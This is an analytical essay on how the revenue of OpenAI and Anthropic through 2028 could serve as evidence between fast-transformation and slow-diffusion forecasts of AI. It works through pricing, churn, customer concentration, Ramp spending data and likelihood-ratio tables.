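Fixed commitments give a company a reason to cut prices later. Once Anthropic has paid for a data center, it is better off selling the computing power at any price above electricity and other running costs than leaving it idle. Suppose a unit of computing costs $100 in total, of which Anthropic has already committed to pay $80. If customers will pay only $50, Anthropic loses $50 by selling to them and $80 by not selling. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers,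 by contrast, can leave whenever they like, which would squeeze margins if demand slowed.

Prices below full cost may be more common in 2027 and 2028, when forecasters will be using revenue to judge between the two views, than they are now. One warning sign would be revenue per dollar of computing falling toward $1 while total revenue kept rising. That would suggest some of the new revenue came from filling capacity that Anthropic had to pay for anyway. But the ratio would also fall if Anthropic spent more on training, so a drop would be a reason to look more closely but wouldn't prove this on its own.

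### When low prices hide growth

Prices can also fall because models become cheaper to serve, in which case revenue growth understates the growth in AI use. The combined run rate has recently grown 2.4x a year. If the average price of a task also fell 40% a year, the number of tasks customers buy would be growing 2.4 / 0.6 = 4x a year.

Opus 5.5 brought a 40% cut of this kind. With an elasticity of −0.5, customers would buy 29% more tasks and pay 23% less in total. With −1.5, they would buy slightly more than twice as many and pay 29% more. They get more out of AI in both cases, but in the first, someone looking only at revenue would conclude that demand had shrunk.

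Price cuts have had a small effect on reported revenue so far. Together with contract discounts, they reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or 3.4%. Without these reductions and with the same usage, revenue would have grown 52% in the quarter instead of 47%. The effect could grow quickly, though, because Anthropic introduces price cuts with new model versions, which soon bring in most of its revenue. Nolan suggests that rivals' price cuts may explain some of the pressure.

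Open-weight models could push prices down further. Any hosting company can offer them without having to recover the cost of training, so competition tends to bring the price close to the cost of the computing. If a customer moves a job that costs $100 a month on Claude to an open model that does it for $20, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic falls by $100 a month, even though the customer gets the same work done. Total spending on AI falls by $80 a month, so revenue for the whole industry would also show a decline.

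This also limits how much the leading companies can charge. They can price well above cost only for work that open models can't yet do well enough. Kimi K3 is about four months behind OpenAI's best models, so a company has perhaps a few months to charge a premium for each improvement, unless customers stay for its security, support or products such as Claude Code.

Anthropic's second-quarter margin is consistent with Amodei's expectation that the few leading developers will keep prices above cost. If he is wrong, a combined run rate of a few hundred billion dollars in 2028 could reflect either limited use or very low prices. Token counts would help distinguish the two if they were adjusted for newer models, which may need more or fewer tokens for the same job.

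## How churn, switching and large customers affect the signal

Even if prices covered every cost, some run-rate revenue could disappear, because most customers can spend less next month. The effect on the forecasts depends on whether those customers move to another AI company or give up on AI, and headline revenue doesn't separate the two.

### Measuring lost business

Customer churn is the share of customers who leave over a period. Revenue churn is the share of revenue a company loses because customers leave or cut back. Net revenue retention compares the same customers' spending a year apart, so it also counts increases.

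Suppose ten firms each pay an AI company $100 a month. A year later, two have left, one has halved its spending and one has tripled it. Customer churn is 20%. Revenue churn is 25%, because the company lost $200 from the two that left and $50 from the one that cut back. The firm that tripled its spending adds $200, so monthly revenue from the original group is now $950 and net revenue retention is 95%.

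With usage-based billing, revenue can fall without any customer leaving. Sacra reports that Anthropic's self-service Enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per employee, with usage charged on top. A firm with 1,000 employees on the plan and $200,000 of usage pays $220,000 a month. If its employees use Claude half as much, the bill drops to $120,000.

Few customers have promised to keep spending. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about ten weeks of revenue at its run rate then. Accounting rules let companies leave out contracts of a year or less, so customers may have committed to more.

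### How fast growth hides churn

A company that loses 3% of its revenue every month keeps 0.97¹², or 69%, after a year and has to replace the other 31% to stay level. The table shows how much new revenue a company starting at $100 needs to reach each growth multiple at that churn rate. The last column shows its growth with the same new sales if churn doubled to 6% a month.

| Growth over the year | New revenue needed | Share that only replaces losses | Growth with 6% monthly churn |
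|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $231 | 13% | 2.8x |
| 2.4x | $171 | 18% | 2.2x |
| 1.3x | $61 | 51% | 1.1x |

When a company's revenue is growing 3x, doubling its churn changes growth by less than the disagreements over whether to book revenue gross or net, but at 1.3x the same doubling nearly stops growth. The rapid growth of 2025 and early 2026 is therefore poor evidence that customers will stay, and churn will become visible only once growth has slowed for other reasons.

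Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% can coexist with large customer losses. If two customers each paid $100 last year, and one leaves while the other now pays $1,800, net revenue retention is 900% even though half the customers have left. In June, PitchBook had put Anthropic's figure at 140–170%, so investors badly underestimated how much existing customers were increasing their spending.

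The figure also covers only customers who were already paying a year earlier. A firm that began a one-year trial during the surge of early 2026 will decide in early 2027 whether to renew, so Anthropic's retention at the end of September can't reflect that decision.

### What Ramp's payment data show

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes the most detailed outside data on who pays for AI. Its AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses. Ramp reads the items on their receipts and bills, and counts a business as an adopter in any month it paid for an AI product. The index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, so it probably undercounts use.

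Ramp's sample, however, leans toward businesses likely to spend more on AI. In an account of its methods, Ramp described its customers as faster-growing and keener on technology than the average American business, though software startups make up less than 10% of them. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September. That appears to be Ramp's figure, so it isn't independent confirmation.

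Surveys give higher numbers than Ramp's because they measure something different. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's figure with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion.

The next table gives the share of businesses on Ramp that paid each AI company. January's figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, April's from Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and October's from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

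| Month in 2026 | Any AI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 46.8% | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 50.6% | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| September | 55.9% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| October | 56.8% | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April. Ramp changed its method between April and September, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, so some of the rise between those months may come from the change.

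Between January and April, the share of businesses paying for Anthropic's products rose by about 15 percentage points, while the share paying for any AI rose by less than 4. Most of Anthropic's new customers were therefore already buying AI from another company. OpenAI's share fell by less than 4 points, so most of those customers seem to have added Claude rather than replaced ChatGPT.

Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of the businesses that pay either company pay both. It also reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor, but because so many businesses pay both companies, "switched" may often mean that a customer moved only part of its work.

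Ramp's spending figures are harder to use than its adoption figures because two measures of spending give very different growth rates. Kharazian reported that AI spending rose 1.65% in October, a pace of 1.2x a year. Token spending (what customers pay for usage) was 8.9% higher in the week ending October 23 than four weeks earlier, a pace of 3x a year. The token figure comes from a subset of customers who use Ramp's tool for tracking token bills.

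Ramp also revises its figures a lot. It first put the July spending of its heaviest AI users at about $7,400 per employee. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* put the July figure at $7,976, and by autumn it was $9,873. A change of a few percent in the latest month therefore means little.

### Dependence on a small number of customers

Ramp estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, the median firm in that top 1% spent about $10,200 per employee per month on AI. The median among all firms paying for AI was $16.32, less than the price of a $20 Claude Pro subscription. Replacing the revenue from one of these heavy users would take about 600 median firms of the same size, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

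Kharazian describes the heavy users as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. If investors stopped funding such companies, many would cut their AI spending at the same time, reducing revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

SaaStr links the third-quarter slowdown in Anthropic's growth to this group, whose spending per employee fell 13% in August and had not fully recovered by September. It also checked whether summer holidays could explain the slowdown. Anthropic would have needed about 8% more third-quarter revenue to add as much as it did in the second quarter. Spending dips about 20% for two weeks around Christmas, which lowers the quarter's total by only 3%, so an August lull would have had to be more than twice as large to explain the shortfall. SaaStr and Kharazian both give more weight to falling prices.

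Anthropic's filing shows a similar dependence on large accounts, though not the same one, since Anthropic also sells to consumers and to firms outside the United States:

- More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, and together they provided 74% of revenue. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.
- Nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. In June, PitchBook had counted more than 1,000 above $1 million.
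- The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic seems to be depending less on its five largest customers. They provided 21% of revenue in the third quarter, down from an implied share of nearly 30% in the first half. If all five halved their spending, Anthropic would lose about a tenth of its revenue, or roughly six weeks of growth at 2.4x a year. That would hurt the quarter's results but change a forecast for 2028 very little.

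Some revenue is also poor evidence of adoption. Anthropic told investors that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who broke its policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer queries a model on a huge scale to train its own. Anthropic may cut these customers off, and their spending doesn't show that AI is useful in the wider economy.

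### Whether agents or employees do the spending

SaaStr describes the top 1% as companies with agents running around the clock, as the fast-transformation view would predict, but Ramp's own data suggest otherwise. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, written with Kharazian, Stevens (2026) reasoned that agents working without people would keep working at weekends. Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. If use were spread evenly over the week, Sunday's share would be 14%.

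The weekly pattern is good evidence that employees start most of the work, but weaker evidence about how much the AI does after that. A programmer who starts twenty agents on Monday morning and checks their work that afternoon produces the same pattern as one who asks twenty questions. The Sunday share could also have fallen because the early users were startup programmers who work weekends and the later ones keep office hours.

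### Resistance to AI bills

Companies began complaining publicly about the cost of AI around the time Anthropic filed its first IPO papers in June. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling companies' worry about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far." By May, Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget on Claude, according to the newsletter *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption*.

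Axios also relayed a consultant's story about a client who accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. If the story is true and Anthropic annualized that month's revenue, the accident alone would have added $6 billion to its run rate, about an eighth of the $47 billion reported in May. The story is secondhand, and the client is unnamed.

The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and found that 40% of them had cut costs by less than 10% with AI, which it summarized as "the value didn't arrive." The survey measured savings, not how many AI projects companies had abandoned. A firm can be disappointed by its savings and still keep paying for AI, and an 8% saving may be worth far more than the AI bill.

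Despite the complaints, Anthropic's run rate rose 38% between May and the end of July. Firms seem to have economized since then. Ramp heard from businesses that had set cheaper models as the default for all staff, and frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by the time Ramp published that finding.

A firm that switches to a cheaper default model may use AI as much as before while paying much less. Uber's overspending is also ambiguous, because a company that uses up its budget early has found more uses for the product than it planned. Uber's 2027 budget would be better evidence.

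### Switching and leaving

When a firm switches between OpenAI and Anthropic, their combined revenue barely changes. That revenue falls by the firm's entire spending if the firm gives up AI, but also if it moves to Google, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI business) or an open-weight model and keeps using AI as much as before.

Such moves have been small among Ramp's customers. In late October, nearly 96% of their token spending went to OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceXAI is growing quickly from a low base. In October, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid it, up 2.2 points in a month, and Kharazian expects it to become a third serious competitor. If it does, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic will become a worse measure of demand for AI.

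Tunguz (2026) reported in *The AI Colander* that AI models keep between under 10% and about 40% of their customers after five months, while software companies keep roughly 90%. These figures exaggerate how many customers leave AI because they track individual models, so a developer who upgrades from one version of Claude to the next counts as a loss for the old one. The figures also come from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models and makes it easy to switch between them.

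An AI company can also lose customers by launching products that compete with theirs. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a rival legal product.

### Why OpenAI's revenue stopped growing

OpenAI's flat autumn is the best recent test of whether customers are switching or spending less on AI. The Wall Street Journal's sources mainly blamed GPT-6.2. Forlini quotes an early tester who praised the model's ability to operate a computer but "genuinely hated" other parts of it and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 for coding.

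GPT-6.2 can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing in October, before the company released the model in November. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth*, by the data vendor TickerTrends (2026), estimated that OpenAI's run rate rose 13.4% in the four weeks to September 24, while the company was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, and only 1.9% between October 2 and November 25. These estimates need caution because they put the run rate at $56 billion in late November, above the Journal's $50 billion, and include an unexplained jump of nearly $5 billion in the eight days before October 2, but the slowdown matches the Journal's account.

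On these dates, a good model raised spending for about a month, and then growth stopped. That would fit with better models driving revenue, but it doesn't show where the extra spending went.

Some of OpenAI's lost sales may have gone to Anthropic. In the four weeks to October 23, OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell from 44% to 35%, and Anthropic's rose from 51% to 60%. Total token spending rose 8.9%, so OpenAI's sales to these customers fell by about 14% and Anthropic's grew by about 28%. The share of businesses paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6%, so firms seem to have moved their usage without closing their accounts.

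Kharazian's figures for the whole of October conflict with this. They show token spending up 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which would mean both companies had stalled. But Anthropic's own run rate rose about 14% that month. Ramp covers only American firms, and a single week can be unusual, so neither of its figures is conclusive.

Forlini also mentions competition from Google's Neon and Amazon's Ergo models, but these came out in late November and early December, too late to explain October.

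The remaining possibility is that customers already have as much AI as they want for now. OpenAI's shortfall included consumers, who mostly pay a flat subscription, so switching to Claude is a less obvious explanation for them. But if demand had run out generally, Anthropic should have stopped growing too, and in October it didn't. Anthropic is now a public company and will have to report its fourth-quarter results. If they show little growth in November and December, general saturation becomes much more likely.

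### What each pattern would show

| Pattern | Combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Which view it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers move between the two | Little change | Neither |
| Customers move to other developers or open models | Falls | Neither |
| Firms do the same work with cheaper models | Falls | Neither, unless they never find more work for AI |
| Firms let trial budgets lapse and don't replace them | Falls | Slow diffusion |
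| Existing customers, in many industries, keep multiplying their spending | Rises | Fast transformation, moderately |

Lapsed trials would support slow diffusion because they would mean that firms had tested AI and could not yet fit it into their work. The firms might return years later, once products and procedures had improved. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something like this outside software. Adoption counts alone would be a poor way to detect this pattern. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* reported no growth in adoption in November 2025, just before the largest surge in revenue so far. Earlier that year, according to The Information's *Sequoia Capital Goes All Out on AI Under New Leaders*, more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions while their spending on direct access to models kept rising.

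The fast view expects existing customers to spend more over time, since firms that hand more work to AI will pay more for it. But successful ordinary software shows the same pattern. Tunguz puts net revenue retention at around 125% for the top quarter of software companies. Anthropic's 900% is far higher, but it covers the first year or two of a new product, when a firm may go from a small trial to use by all its programmers. If the figure stayed at 300% or more for customers in their third and fourth years, ordinary software would be a poor comparison.

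It would also matter which customers were expanding. Engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Customer service teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, the first sign in these data of large spending outside software. Kharazian expects these teams to choose cheaper models, however. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that in the third quarter these companies spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it. A tenfold increase would greatly raise Anthropic's revenue, but it would still be less than 1% of these companies' expenses and would not require AI to replace many of their workers.

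## How far each revenue outcome through 2028 should change a forecast

Both the fast-transformation and slow-diffusion forecasts could remain plausible even if existing customers keep multiplying their spending. A forecaster therefore needs to know how large an increase would favor one over the other, and how strongly.

The table applies different growth multiples to today's combined run rate of about $130 billion and compares the 2028 result with the paths each view implies. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

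| Growth a year | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | Beside the slow-diffusion view | Beside the fast-transformation view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 195 | 290 | Above LEAP's adoption forecast for the whole industry (180–230) | Too low, unless companies hold models back or powerful AI comes late |
| 2x | 260 | 520 | Close to Erdil's rule restarted from today's revenue (470) | Below what the recent 2.4x pace would give |
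| 3x | 390 | 1,170 | 2.5 times Erdil's restarted rule | Low end of what the AI Futures Project's forecast implies (1,000–3,300) |
| 5x | 650 | 3,250 | More than the world spends on software, cloud services and advertising together | High end of the same range |
| 10x | 1,300 | 13,000 | Out of the question | Larsen's trend line, which has Anthropic alone at 10,000 |

A shortage of computing may keep revenue from reaching the 5x row, however strong demand is. On Amodei's estimates, the industry will add 130–195 gigawatts from 2026 through 2028, which would cost $1.3–2.9 trillion a year. In his example, companies earn $150 for every $100 they spend on computing. At that ratio, the added computing would support $2–4.4 trillion in revenue for all AI companies together. To reach $3.3 trillion, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to take most of the industry's revenue or earn much more from each dollar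 of computing. Even someone who expects fast transformation should hesitate to assign much probability to the two companies' revenue exceeding $3 trillion by 2028.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is on one view divided by how probable it is on the other. A forecaster multiplies their starting odds by it:

odds afterwards = starting odds × likelihood ratio

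Suppose someone thinks the two views are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. They then see a result that had a 35% chance under the fast view and a 13% chance under the slow view. The ratio is 35/13, or about 2.7, so the odds become 2.7 to 1 and the fast view's probability rises to 2.7/3.7, or 73%. A result that was equally likely under both views has a ratio of 1 and should not change the forecast, even if it looks impressive.

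The percentages in the next table are illustrative, and nobody on either side has endorsed them. The last three columns give the probability of the fast view after each result for people who started at 50%, 10% and 80%.

| Combined run rate, end of 2028 | Slow view | Fast view | Likelihood ratio | From 50% | From 10% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $300 billion | 35% | 10% | 0.29 | 22% | 3% | 53% |
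| $300 billion to $1 trillion | 50% | 25% | 0.5 | 33% | 5% | 67% |
| $1–3 trillion | 13% | 35% | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 92% |
| Above $3 trillion | 2% | 30% | 15 | 94% | 62% | 98% |

People whose starting forecasts are far apart will still be far apart after seeing the revenue. After revenue of $1–3 trillion, the person who started with a 10% probability of fast transformation still thinks slow diffusion is about three times as likely. After revenue under $300 billion, the person who started at 80% still slightly favors fast transformation. The person who started at 50% should expect the result to change their forecast by about 25 percentage points on average, up or down.

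The calculation also assumes that one of the two views is right. Someone who thinks AI will be a trillion-dollar industry in 2028 but won't transform the economy until the late 2030s holds neither view, so the table would need another column for theirs. A forecaster who has already updated on revenue at the end of 2027 would count the same growth twice by applying the table again to 2028. The second update should use the probability of the 2028 figure given the 2027 one under each view.

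### What continued tripling would show

If revenue tripled for two more years, it would reach $1.17 trillion, which should move an undecided forecaster to less than the 73% probability of fast transformation given for the $1–3 trillion band. The 73% applies to the whole band, but $1.1 trillion is much easier to reconcile with slow diffusion than $2.9 trillion is.

Replacing each view's percentages with a smooth bell curve on a logarithmic scale removes this problem. The curves that fit best have medians of about $410 billion for the slow view and $1.6 trillion for the fast view. For someone starting at 50%, they give these results:

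| Growth a year | End of 2028 | Likelihood ratio | Fast view's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $520 billion | 0.5 | 34% |
| 2.4x | $750 billion | 0.8 | 43% |
| 3x | $1.17 trillion | 1.3 | 57% |
| 5x | $3.25 trillion | 7 | 87% |

Revenue of about $940 billion, or growth of 2.7x a year, would favor neither forecast. Continued tripling would therefore favor fast transformation only moderately, even though hardly any company of that size has grown so fast. Growth at the recent pace of 2.4x would shift a forecast only slightly toward slow diffusion.

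### Which conclusions survive other numbers

The slow view's percentages are probably too confident for someone who has already been surprised by 2026. They might restart from today's revenue and put 20%, 50%, 25% and 5% on the four bands. The fast view's percentages may also be too confident, because computing is limited and companies may hold models back. A more cautious version might be 20%, 35%, 35% and 10%. The table shows the fast view's probability after each result, starting from 50% each time.

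| Percentages used | Under $300 billion | $300 billion to $1 trillion | $1–3 trillion | Above $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22% | 33% | 73% | 94% |
| Slow view restarted from today's revenue | 33% | 33% | 58% | 86% |
| More cautious fast view | 36% | 41% | 73% | 83% |
| Both changes | 50% | 41% | 58% | 67% |
| Both views bolder* | 10% | 24% | 85% | 98% |

\* Slow view 45%, 48%, 6% and 1%; fast view 5%, 15%, 35% and 45%.

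In every row, revenue between $300 billion and $1 trillion mildly favors slow diffusion, and revenue above $1 trillion favors fast transformation. The strength of the evidence at the extremes is much less certain. The 94% in the original example depends heavily on assuming only a 2% chance of revenue above $3 trillion under the slow view, and nobody has good grounds for choosing 2% over 5%. Revenue under $300 billion could be fairly strong evidence for the slow view or no evidence at all, depending on how many explanations for low revenue proponents of the fast view accept in advance.

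### What forecasting platforms expect

Forecasting platforms give a few probabilities, but most are for a single company reaching $100 billion in revenue, which is now a low threshold. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) covers revenue in 2027. The forecast was 82.5% in June 2026, with only two forecasters shown. It had been near 45% in September 2025, judging by *Will the community prediction be higher than 45.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), a Metaculus side question with 84 forecasters.

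Whether Anthropic earns $100 billion in revenue in 2027 no longer distinguishes between the fast-transformation and slow-diffusion forecasts. If it ends 2026 with a run rate of about $90 billion, that run rate needs to grow only about 1.2x during 2027 for the year's revenue to reach $100 billion.

On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the chance that OpenAI's 2028 revenue would reach $100 billion was 57% in May 2026, up from 25% the previous November. OpenAI would have to grow about 1.6x a year from its present $50 billion to get there. In November 2025, Manifold also listed a 7% chance of $3 trillion or more in 2028. Long shots in small play-money markets often trade too high because traders gain very little by correcting them, so this is weak evidence for a 7% forecast.

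Traders overestimated revenue in the only market with a result so far. In June 2026, traders in Manifold's *Anthropic highest annualized revenue run rate by end of September 2026* put the chance of $90 billion or more at 50% and of $100 billion or more at 37%. The actual run rate was about $71 billion. Most forecasters in 2025 had expected too little growth, but these traders were betting just after the fastest growth on record and seem to have assumed it would continue.

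The companies' own forecasts moved just as much. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's most optimistic projection for 2028 revenue was $70 billion (Muppidi, *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow*). A later plan had revenue reaching $55 billion in 2027 (Muppidi, *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%*), and by August 2026 the figure for 2028 was $190–200 billion. Measured against the 2025 plan, almost any 2028 result will seem to support the fast view. People on both sides should write down their percentages now, since by 2028 they will be tempted to remember whichever forecast fits.

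### Why low revenue need not refute the fast view

Powerful AI could exist in 2028 without earning much, because companies might not sell it. On November 30, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei may extend that delay if safety and security work falls short.

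These steps will probably cost little revenue at first, because the models already on sale stay available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors don't seem to have expected a large loss of sales. The effect on capabilities may be small too. The AI Futures Project modeled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

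A longer pause could change the evidence a great deal. Suppose combined revenue is on course to triple every year, and all growth stops for a while before resuming at the same rate:

- After a six-week stop, the run rate at the end of 2028 is about $1.03 trillion instead of $1.17 trillion.
- After a six-month stop, it is about $680 billion.

The six-month stop moves the result into the next lower band. Someone using the original percentages would then give the fast view 33% instead of 73%, although AI's abilities had not changed. This is close to a worst case, because customers would keep adopting the models already on sale, and if only one company paused, many of its customers would buy from the other.

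Some people who expect fast transformation are also asking for such pauses. Lifland and colleagues assumed no substantial slowdown in their November forecast but called for one in the same update. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a full pause but proposes laws that would limit how fast companies can use AI to build better AI. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Nolan reports that Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60–90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. If governments adopt rules like these, revenue in 2028 will be a poor test of a forecast that assumed no such rules.

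Computing kept for research would have a similar effect. Suppose the two companies would earn $1.17 trillion if they used half their computing to serve customers. If AI researchers became so productive that the companies cut that share to 30%, and each unit of computing used for customers earned as much as before, revenue would be about $700 billion. The fast view would be right, but the published revenue would be mild evidence for the slow view.

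Competition could make revenue understate even more how much work AI does. If AI does work that would cost $6 trillion in wages and sells for a fifth of that, AI companies earn $1.2 trillion. If rivals push the price down to a twentieth, AI companies earn $300 billion for the same work.

Outsiders could check for signs of each explanation. Held-back models should show up in the reports of outside evaluators, and a price war should show up as a fall in the price of a given task. A shift of computing toward research would be harder to see, though a company that limits how much its customers can use while buying more chips is probably making that shift. Revenue under $300 billion would count heavily against fast transformation if the best models were on sale, customers could buy as much as they wanted, and prices had not collapsed.

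### Why high revenue need not confirm it

Coding tools alone might bring in $1 trillion a year. Among the top 1% of AI spenders on Ramp, the median firm spent about $10,200 per employee in October, or about $122,000 at an annual rate. At that rate, 8 million employees would bring AI companies about $1 trillion a year, and the world has tens of millions of programmers.

This would still be a lot to expect by 2028. Programmers in many countries earn far less than $122,000, and some heavy users are venture-backed firms that may be spending more than their sales justify. But if AI changed software completely and hospitals hardly at all, that would fit slow diffusion well, and Kapoor already treats coding as a special case.

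The same calculation fails above $3 trillion. Firms spending at that rate would need about 25 million employees, which is most of the world's programmers, so that much revenue would almost certainly have to come from other kinds of work as well.

Advertising can also raise revenue without AI doing anyone's job. The Information reported that OpenAI expected advertising revenue of $11 billion in 2027 and $102 billion in 2030, more than a third of its projected 2030 total, though the publication doubted that anyone could take forecasts so far ahead seriously. If advertising grew at a constant rate between those years, it would bring in about $23 billion in 2028. That would be too little to matter if the two companies' combined revenue were $1 trillion, but it would be about 8% of a $300 billion total.

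### The figure to watch

The most useful single number is the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, counting only the share each company keeps from sales through cloud providers. If a third developer becomes a serious competitor, the total should include its AI revenue.

The choice between net and gross booking matters most when revenue is near a boundary between outcomes. If partner sales explain most of the gap between the $70 billion that Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for OpenAI in September and the net $50 billion, gross booking adds 40%. If OpenAI had a net run rate of $500 billion at the end of 2028 and Anthropic had $400 billion, counting OpenAI's sales gross would raise the total from $900 billion to $1.1 trillion. That accounting choice alone would move an undecided forecaster who used the original percentages from 33% to 73%.

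The date of a run rate also matters. Anthropic warns in its filing, as Ehsan notes, that holiday usage can swing its run rate. Based on the Christmas dip in Ramp's data, a run rate taken on December 31 could understate usage by about 10%. Four times the fourth quarter's recognized revenue would be safer, though it reflects revenue around mid-November.

Splitting total revenue by customer and by use would improve the evidence more than any of these corrections. Growth from customers in their third or fourth year of paying would change a forecast more than growth from new customers. Revenue outside software would change it most, because it distinguishes a coding boom from a wider change.

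As an illustration, suppose revenue lands between $1 trillion and $3 trillion, and the chance that more than half of it comes from outside software is 70% under the fast view and 30% under the slow view. If more than half does, the likelihood ratio rises from 2.7 to 6.3 (2.7 × 70/30), and a forecaster who started at 50% moves to 86% on the fast view. If less than half does, the ratio falls to about 1.2, and the forecaster moves only to 54%.

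Outsiders can only partly make this split today. Anthropic's prospectus gives net revenue retention and the average spending of non-coding users on its Enterprise subscription, but no total for revenue outside software. OpenAI has published neither figure. According to Forlini, OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, so both companies should be filing audited accounts by the end of 2028. Investors, like forecasters, will then have reason to ask where the revenue comes from.
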